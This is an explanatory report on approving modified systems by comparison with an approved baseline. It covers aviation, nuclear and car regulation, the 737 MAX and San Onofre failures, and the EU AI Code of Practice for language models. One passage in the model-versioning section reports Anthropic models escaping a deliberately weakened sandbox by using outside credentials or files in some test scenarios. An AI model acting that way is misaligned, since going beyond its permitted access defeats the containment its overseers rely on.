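# Approving a modified AI model by comparison with an approved one: precedents from aviation, nuclear power and cars

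## Approving a change instead of a whole system

Change-based assurance is the practice of approving a modified system by assessing the modification and relying on the original system's approval for everything else. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations and cars all work this way, mostly for practical reasons. An airliner has millions of parts, its manufacturer keeps changing them for decades, and a new pump gives no new reason to doubt the landing gear. It is much less clear whether the practice can work for large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers would find it useful because they replace their models every few months.

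### A corrected fault in a flight computer

Suppose a company makes a flight computer that regulators approved some years ago. Pilots report that the altitude reading sometimes freezes for a second when two sensors disagree. The company's engineers trace the problem to one software routine and rewrite it.

The baseline is the approved software, in a fixed and recorded version, and the change is the rewritten routine. To get the baseline approved, the company worked through DO-178C, the standard that US and European authorities accept for airborne software. According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, the standard contains objectives for each process in the software's life, activities that satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been satisfied. A full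 reassessment would repeat all of this, from the planning documents to the last test, for a program in which nearly every line is unchanged.

The engineers begin instead with a change impact analysis, a documented search for everything the change could affect. The FAA, the US regulator, describes the steps in its non-binding *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017). The engineers identify the baseline, summarise the changes, and list the reported problems they plan to correct and any functions they plan to add. Then they check for effects on the software's criticality level, the development tools, the processor, the configuration data, the interfaces, and the requirements, design and code. Tools are included because a new version of a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can alter the behaviour of lines that no programmer touched.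 The FAA also wants engineers to look beyond the items they edited to the items that the edit affects, and to describe the impact on each one and the work needed to meet the standard again.

In the flight computer, the analysis might find that the change to the altitude routine could affect the autopilot, which reads the altitude, but not the radio tuning. The engineers then rerun the tests for the altitude routine and the autopilot. These are called regression tests, and they check whether a change has broken something that worked before. For the radio tuning, the engineers ask for certification credit, meaning the authority's agreement that they need not produce again the evidence it has already accepted. The company avoids repeating the reviews and tests for the radio tuning and every other part that the analysis clears. The amount of work saved depends on the program. If every routine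 writes to the same memory, the analysis may clear very little. Regulators also sort changes by size beforehand, and a large enough change does not qualify for the shorter approval process.

### Three assumptions

The practice depends on three things being true:

1. The regulator was right to approve the baseline.
2. The engineers can put a boundary around the change's effects.
3. The modified system will do the same job, in the same conditions, as the old one.

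Approvals can be wrong. Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who led the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that the Nimrod's safety documents of 2004–05 declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The documents had missed obvious risks, and anyone who approved a modified Nimrod by comparison with that approval would have repeated its mistakes.

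The effects of a change can also spread beyond its boundary. At Flixborough in England in 1974, a modification to a chemical plant failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane at high pressure and temperature, and the vapour exploded (Allison, 1995). A perfect inspection of the plant as first built would not have found that danger. In a flight computer, an engineer can follow the altitude value through the code and see which parts use it. Training a neural network changes an enormous number of values at once, and no engineer wrote any of them for a particular purpose, so it is much harder to tell how far an effect spreads.

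An aviation rule shows why the job should stay the same. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets a company reuse its older software development processes on a new project if they have no known deficiencies and the company has already used them for software at least as critical in a certified product. A company that had used them only for cabin lighting couldn't reuse them for flight controls under this rule. This condition is hard to apply to language models, which often have no particular job to hold constant. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that developers will often have to justify releasing a model to many users who can do open-ended things with it. People will also use a more capable successor for tasks the old model did badly, so the model's uses will change too.

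### Safety cases

In several of these industries, approval rests on a document called a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes as its starting point the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues break it into four parts: the objectives (what counts as safe enough), the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

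When somebody modifies a system, the scope is the most important part of its safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model, with a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the developer uses up the margin, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one.

Safety cases came out of British industry, mostly in response to accidents. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led Parliament to pass the first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The consultancy Risktec, in *Regulatory reform*, traces the safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, and its spread to the Flixborough explosion and the 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy. On 6 July 1988 the Piper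 Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore safety division of the Health and Safety Executive, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government look at the weaknesses in their rules. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its purchasing in 1996.

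The new documents replaced an older way of regulating, in which the authority wrote detailed technical requirements and a company showed that it had complied. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six UK industries and describes how regulators now set goals, and a company has to demonstrate that it has reached them by whatever means suit its technology. But Haddon-Cave's complaint about the Nimrod was that the whole regime had sunk into "paper safety", with long documents, obscure language and conclusions that the writers had assumed at the start. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The difficulty is greater for AI, where AISI judged in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, because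 the argument would depend on research that nobody had done.

A safety case for a large system takes a lot of work, so engineers have devised ways to divide it into modules or to write a delta safety case that covers only the differences from the baseline.

### How developers make and modify a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters, runs a huge quantity of text through the network, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. A checkpoint is a saved version of the parameters from any point in training.

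The pretrained network can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which many writers count as a kind of fine-tuning, they score the model's attempts at tasks and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In distillation, they train one model on another's outputs, so that it picks up some of the other model's abilities without copying its parameters.

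Finally, a product includes more than its network, and developers can change the other parts without training anything. These parts include the standing instructions placed before the user's text, tools such as web search, filters that block some requests, and the limit on how long the model may work on a problem before it answers.

From the smallest departure to the largest, the modifications run roughly as follows.

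| Modification | What the developer does | What becomes of the old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Change outside the network | Edits instructions, tools, filters or running time | Identical |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the existing network further on selected examples | Shifted, often slightly; still recognisable |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the existing network further on scored attempts | Shifted, sometimes a long way; still recognisable |
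| Distillation | Trains a different network on the old one's outputs | Absent, though some behaviour passes across |
| New pretraining run | Starts again from random numbers | Absent; the two models may share only a name |

"Recognisable" here means that the old and new models' parameters can be usefully compared one by one. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, every old parameter normally has a counterpart in the same position, and an engineer can subtract one from the other. After a new pretraining run, the subtraction is useless even if the design is unchanged, because training began from different random numbers and the parameter in the same position will play a different role in the network. The order of the middle rows is loose, since heavy fine-tuning can change a network more than brief reinforcement learning does. A single release may also combine changes from several rows.

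A small entry in the table can still have a large effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone may use it. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, the filters intervened about 55% less often with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. So if Anthropic retunes a filter, some users get their answers from a different network, even though no parameters have changed.

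A model's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by reinforcement learning on an existing network from another company, Moonshot AI, according to *Models & labs* from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. From 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin, Google will send requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, so a customer's software can request the old model and get the new one. Behaviour can also vary widely within one family. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The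 later models did much better, but this also means that a measurement on Mythos 5 told an assessor very little about Mythos 5.2.

### How often developers replace their models

Those three Mythos versions came out within five months. Anthropic released the first, with its public counterpart Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and version 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI has moved at about the same speed. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* puts that a little under two months after OpenAI's previous family of models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed eleven weeks later, on 17 November. The gap between versions 6.1 and 6.2 of OpenAI's cheaper Sol line was seven weeks, according to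 the release dates in endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a list that volunteers maintain.

The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between the start of 2026 and 18 November, or nearly one a week, with twelve of them in the last six weeks. The total counts some small models separately from the flagships they are sold alongside, so it overstates how often any one model gets a successor.

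Developers also retire old models. *Model deprecations* states that Anthropic does this to free capacity for new releases and gives at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025, on 5 August 2026, and will retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after fourteen months. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks which model the undated name gpt-5-mini will point to once the dated version is gone. An assessor needs that answer to establish a baseline.

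An airline that distrusts a new flight computer can usually keep flying with the old one for a while. Customers who use these models through the developer's own service cannot keep using a retired model, because requests to it fail. Anthropic advises them to test their applications on the replacement well before the retirement date. A full assessment that took a year would finish at about the time the model was retired, and the assessors would have to start again on its successor.

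## Sorting changes by how much review they need

A regulator that cannot reassess a whole system after every change has to decide which changes need close review. The company usually classifies its own change first, using the regulator's published criteria. This classification determines how much evidence the company must produce and whether anyone outside it will examine the change. A mistake here is worse than most later ones, because a misclassified change may skip the test that would have revealed the mistake.

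### Aircraft

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and a manufacturer that alters the design needs approval for the change too. In the US, the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* (14 CFR 21.93) defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. According to the FAA, the certificate holder classifies each change, and some companies may approve their own minor changes before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the company must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the regulations, and sign a statement saying so.

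This definition works if engineers can predict a change's effects well enough to call them negligible before testing. They can do that for a new seat bracket, but they would need test results to judge the effects of retraining a neural network.

Aviation regulators also sort changes by which edition of the safety rules applies. The rules get stricter over time, so if manufacturers could forever update a design approved in 1967 under the 1967 rules, they would have a good reason never to start a new one. In 2000 the FAA responded to a trend toward fewer completely new designs and more old designs with many changes by issuing *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, known as the Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101).

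Under this rule, the change and the areas it affects must normally meet the regulations in force on the day the company applies. The company may use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", if the part in question is unaffected, or if meeting the newer edition would add little safety or be impractical. To judge significance, the FAA considers the change together with relevant earlier ones, so that a manufacturer can't avoid the newer regulations by splitting a redesign into small changes. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

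Rewriting the altitude routine in the imaginary flight computer would probably be a major change, because pilots rely on the altitude. It would not be a significant one, since the aircraft is built the same way and flies the same missions.

Substantial changes rank above significant ones. Under 14 CFR 21.19, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate nearly everything again. These are the only changes for which comparison with the baseline no longer reduces the review, because even a significant change leaves the unaffected parts of the aircraft under their old approval.

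The FAA slightly narrowed the scope of the review in 2012. The original rule required a company to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) instead required it to show that the change and the areas affected by the change complied. The agency presented this as a clarification. The narrower scope is relevant to what happened with the 737 MAX.

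### Nuclear power stations

The operator of a US reactor holds a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and keeps a final safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant, the accidents it could suffer and the calculations showing that it would survive them. The report is the baseline. Under 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives in full, the operator may change the plant without asking the NRC unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. In plain words, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

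1. make an accident already in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident already in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. open the way to a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. open the way to a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
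7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from the methods of calculation on which the report relies.

Criteria 1 to 4 are about how much worse things get, and 5 and 6 are about whether anything new can go wrong. Criterion 8 instead covers changes to the method of calculation, because an operator who changes the method could make a worse plant look as good as the old one. An operator can still adjust parts of the existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can switch to a different method without an amendment only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

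The operator makes all these judgments itself. It must keep written records of its reasons and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. An inspector may therefore not read the reasoning until long after the equipment starts running.

These criteria are hard to apply to digital equipment. Reactors have several redundant channels of safety instruments so that one broken instrument doesn't leave the plant unprotected. If an operator replaces them all with digital instruments running the same software, one programming error can disable every channel at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The operator then has to judge whether this is a "more than minimal" increase in the likelihood of a malfunction, but software doesn't wear out, and nobody has a trustworthy failure rate for undiscovered programming errors.

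In Supplement 1 to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22 (2018), the NRC accepted a qualitative argument. The operator looks at the design features that would prevent or contain a failure, the quality of the development process, and the equipment's operating history. If these together make a common-cause failure much less likely than the failures already in the safety report, the operator may go ahead without an amendment. The NRC did not aim this guidance at the wholesale replacement of the systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, worked through the criteria for digital changes in Appendix D to its guidance NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in 2020. The appendix covers, for example, combining functions that used to sit in separate devices, so that one fault can now disable both.

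A developer that serves one language model to millions of people faces the shared-software problem in full, because every copy has the same faults. The developer can say much less about the model's design features, because nobody designed its parameters individually.

### Cars

Two quite different documents govern changes to cars. ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which carmakers use voluntarily or because their customers insist. When a carmaker starts from an existing component, its engineers do an impact analysis to establish whether they have changed the component, the environment it will work in, or both, and then decide which safety activities to repeat. No authority has to approve this decision, though the standard provides for independent review inside the development process.

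UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in 2021, is law in the EU, Japan and a number of other countries. There, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Manufacturers now also change the software in cars after selling them, which makes approval more complicated. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts three years. For each update, the manufacturer must then assess and record whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval, or adds, alters or disables functions in a way that matters to that approval. If it does, the manufacturer must get the authority to extend the approval, or sometimes issue a new one, before releasing the update.

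The regulation also has a numbering system that would help with language models. Approved software can carry an identification number tied to the relevant regulation, and the manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car. A developer's model name doesn't reliably identify the model, as the rerouting of gemini-2.5-pro showed.

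An update that does not change the approved characteristics needs no extension of the type approval, however much it changes the rest of the car. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so there is no type approval to extend.

| Regime | Who classifies the change | On what evidence | What brings in the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer; the FAA decides whether a change is significant or substantial | Expected effect on airworthiness; whether the certification assumptions still hold | A major change, though the FAA may delegate much of the review; a substantial change needs a new certificate |
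| Reactors (US) | The operator | Written comparison with the safety analysis report | Any of the eight criteria, or a change to the technical specifications |
| Cars, UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer, under procedures that an authority has certified | Recorded assessment of each update's effect on approved systems | An effect on an approved system or characteristic |
| Cars, ISO 26262 | The developer's engineers | Impact analysis of the component and its environment | Nothing in the standard itself |

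In every row the company holds most of the information and makes the first judgment. A full reassessment is rare. Even when a reactor operator's change fails one of the eight tests, the regulator reviews the change and the rest of the plant keeps its existing approval. The arrangement depends on the company knowing when to ask for a review, and on the regulator's staff being able to notice when it should have asked but didn't.

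### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied on 30 June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a derivative of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA granted the amended certificate on 8 March 2017. Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is the best account of how change-based assurance failed.

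The size and position of the MAX's new engines changed how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for a particular high-speed turn in which the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling requirements.

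Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote of the system's "evolution" from relatively benign to much more aggressive. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension, so an assessor reading them would have been assessing the earlier design.

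The paperwork made this harder to notice. Because the MAX was a derivative, many of its certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737. The description of MCAS was scattered among several of them, and different groups at the FAA heard about different pieces. The review team believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the regulations had never anticipated. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots normally use to raise and lower the nose.

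The FAA had also handed much of the work to Boeing. US law lets the agency delegate approvals to designated people inside a company. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans and added more later. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

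The safety analysis relied on several weak assumptions. One was that a pilot would recognise an erroneous MCAS command and respond within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to correct. But the four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The review found no studies that supported the guidance, and some that showed much longer delays, including a NASA study of working airline pilots. Meanwhile, the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of it either.

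Boeing's probability analysis had a similar problem. Boeing classified the relevant MCAS failure as "hazardous", a category that required a probability of no more than one in ten million. The analysis multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in certain flying conditions, so the system could be a thousand times more likely to fail and still meet the requirement. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance that, in the review team's view, was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

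MCAS relied on a sensor reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Investigators suspected that in both crashes one malfunctioning sensor had falsely indicated a stall, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, where they had been good enough for informing the pilots, but MCAS now let their readings move the tail. No change affected the sensors themselves, so under the rule they lay outside "the change and areas affected by the change", even though the change depended on them.

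The review recommended that the FAA add a third category, "areas affecting a change", because the existing rule traces effects downstream from the modified part and neglects its inputs. The team also wanted regulators to treat the whole aircraft as affected until the manufacturer shows otherwise, and to count changes in software or in the crew's role when deciding whether a change is substantial. The FAA's guidance at the time concentrated on large structural changes, so a manufacturer could give software new authority over the flight controls and still fall well short of the threshold for a substantial change.

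The review also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in choosing an amended certificate over a new one. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. So the crashes can't be attributed to Boeing evading the classification test. The review team held that the rule was meant to start from the whole aircraft, but the FAA's 2012 wording directed readers toward individual changes, and Boeing's submissions evaluated the changes one by one.

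The FAA (2022) reviewed three faults in MCAS: its use of a single angle-of-attack sensor, its tendency to repeat its commands, and the extent of its authority over the stabiliser. Before the aircraft flew again, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to limit how often and how far it can act. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA even where the agency has delegated the approval. This includes the safety assessment of any system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments, a revision the review team had urged it to speed up.

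The Changed Product Rule has changed much less. The text in force in August 2026 still covers only "the change and areas affected by the change", with no equivalent of the review's "areas affecting a change". The automatic triggers for a significant change are still the two described above.

There are serious arguments for the process, some of them from the review itself. In his cover letter, Hart cites a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and one passenger death on a US airline in more than ten years. The team judged the Changed Product Rule effective for discrete changes, and it accepted that delegation, which most authorities use, need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. Requiring a new certificate for every modified airliner would also give manufacturers a reason to leave old equipment in place.

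The safety record is good evidence that the method works for most changes to most aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the method works for automated functions that interact with other equipment and with surprised pilots, where the review found the failure. The record is an average over many aircraft and many changes, so a method can handle a new winglet well and MCAS poorly without the average showing the problem before a fatal accident.

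### San Onofre

At the San Onofre nuclear station in California, the classification test itself was sound enough. The operator fed it a wrong calculation.

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them, making steam that drives the turbines. The tube walls are one of the barriers that hold in radioactivity. When San Onofre's original generators were wearing out, its operator, Southern California Edison, ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The replacements had to fit the same space and do the same job, but Mitsubishi used a different tube alloy, changed the structure that supported the tubes, and added several hundred more tubes.

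Edison evaluated the replacements under 10 CFR 50.59 and concluded that the new design as a whole did not need the NRC's prior approval, though it obtained amendments for some related technical specifications. It installed the new generators in Unit 2 during an outage that ended in 2010 and in Unit 3 during one that ended in early 2011.

On 31 January 2012, after less than a year of operation, a tube in Unit 3 leaked a very small amount of radioactivity and the operators shut the reactor down. When engineers tested other worn tubes under pressure, eight failed. In July 2012, the NRC's inspection team reported that vibration had caused the wear. Steam was moving past the tubes much faster than Mitsubishi's computer model had predicted, and in one region of the generator the tubes were swinging into one another. Mitsubishi had designed the supports to restrain the tubes mainly in one direction,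 but the tubes moved in the other.

The second criterion is whether the change makes a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely. The correct answer was yes, but Edison answered no because the model predicted that the tubes would hardly vibrate. An operator can apply all eight criteria conscientiously and still get the wrong result if it has not checked the analysis behind its answers, and the NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify the adequacy of the design. Inspectors also questioned how Edison had treated its change of structural-analysis software, which bore on the eighth criterion.

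Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at 70% power. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board sided with Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, and ruled that the NRC's handling of the restart amounted to a licence amendment, which gives the public a right to a hearing. The next month Edison permanently retired both reactors, although the replacement generators had been meant to keep the plant running for decades.

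In 2014 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's evaluation when they looked at it in 2009, before the installation. Critics argued that a design with so many differences needed a licence amendment. Defenders reply that an amendment might not have helped, because NRC reviewers would have received the same calculation from the same manufacturer, and they rarely rebuild a vendor's flow model from scratch. The plant's other protections also worked, since the operators detected the leak and shut the reactor down safely.

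The reply is plausible, but as a defense of 50.59 it depends on the fuller review being weak as well. An independent reviewer would at least have had a reason to ask whether anyone had tested the model on a generator of this size and shape, though neither side can show what would have happened under the fuller review.

The NRC responded mainly through inspection guidance and staff training. It left the rule itself unchanged, and the current text lists no amendments between 2007 and 2024. The NRC may now loosen its requirements. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a large revision of its licensing rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators could choose to use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency of accidents such as core damage, to show that a change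 has no more than a minimal effect. They could also make some changes to their calculation methods without prior approval if they follow an NRC-approved programme for checking models and quantifying their uncertainty. The agency held public meetings on the proposal in August, as Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported, and Nieh hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027.

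The NRC argues that modern simulations are more accurate than the old ones, and reasonably complains that the present rule can force an operator to seek an amendment just for using a better tool. The proposal would shift the regulator's attention from each model to the process that establishes whether a model is credible, much as UN Regulation 156 has authorities certify a carmaker's update procedures. That process failed at San Onofre. A risk assessment would have used a failure rate for the tubes, which would also have been wrong unless someone had discovered the error in the flow model.

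## When a modified AI model must be assessed again

AI developers must also decide which changes require a new assessment, under much newer rules. The EU has a detailed test for comparing a new model with an approved one. American state laws mostly let the developer set the threshold, and developers' own policies have moved from numerical triggers toward judgment.

### The EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

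The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

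The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for calling the risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident with a similar model. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold.

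A developer can skip some of this work by comparing the new model, risk by risk, with one that has already been assessed. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A new model might qualify for the shortcut on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

The Code calls the baseline a safe reference model. A model may serve as one for a given risk if:

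1. it went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the Commission's AI Office has received the report on it;
2. the developer can see enough of its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted if the developer built the model or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters;
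3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model if:

1. the developer, having gone through the process of identifying risks, foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark (a standard test that is quick to run), although the developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk;
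3. the developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code does not specify how wide this margin must be.

Most of this resembles 10 CFR 50.59, under which American reactor operators must also check whether a change could cause a new kind of accident or make a known one more than minimally worse. But a reactor's baseline is a safety report that the regulator has reviewed, whereas the Code accepts a model that was on sale in June 2025 as a baseline even though nobody assessed it under the Code's own process. Without this provision, developers would have had nothing to compare with when the Code came out, because no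 model had yet been through the process. The missing assessment also matters less over time. A new model must score no higher than its baseline, so a model from early 2025 can serve as the baseline only for new models that are weak by today's standards.

The status brings four exemptions:

- The developer need not have independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk.
- After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards.
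- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- If the status holds for every risk the developer has identified, it need not update its report on a leading model every six months.

The developer still has to assess the model itself and explain in its report to the AI Office how the model meets the criteria. The AI Office normally gets this report by the day of release, whereas an American reactor operator may wait two years to send in a summary. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before the release. The status mainly removes checks by outsiders, so the people most likely to notice a mistake in the developer's comparison may never see the model. The status can also lapse if the reference model loses its standing. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

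Few flagship models are likely to qualify, because developers usually release a successor when it scores higher on some test. The status suits minor revisions and the cheaper or smaller models that a company sells alongside its best one. Under a separate exemption, a developer need not follow the Code's security measures, which protect a model's parameters from theft, if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

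### Which changes make a new model

The Code applies to models, so applying it requires deciding when a modified model has become a different one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Under this reading, a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning never produce a legally new model, even if the company gives the result a new name. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw.

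This sensibly keeps a company from escaping its duties by renaming a model, and keeps it responsible for the model as it changes. But an assessor can learn very little from the legal category about how much the model has changed. Two releases can be the same model in law and behave very differently, so the need for reassessment depends on whether the change has materially undermined the earlier case.

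Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Cognition, which made SWE-2.1 from Moonshot AI's network, would have to make this calculation if it offered the model in the EU.

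Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A modifier reaches the threshold by using a third of that, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what the modifier could otherwise use in this example. For a smaller general-purpose model, the substitute is a third of 10²³ FLOP.

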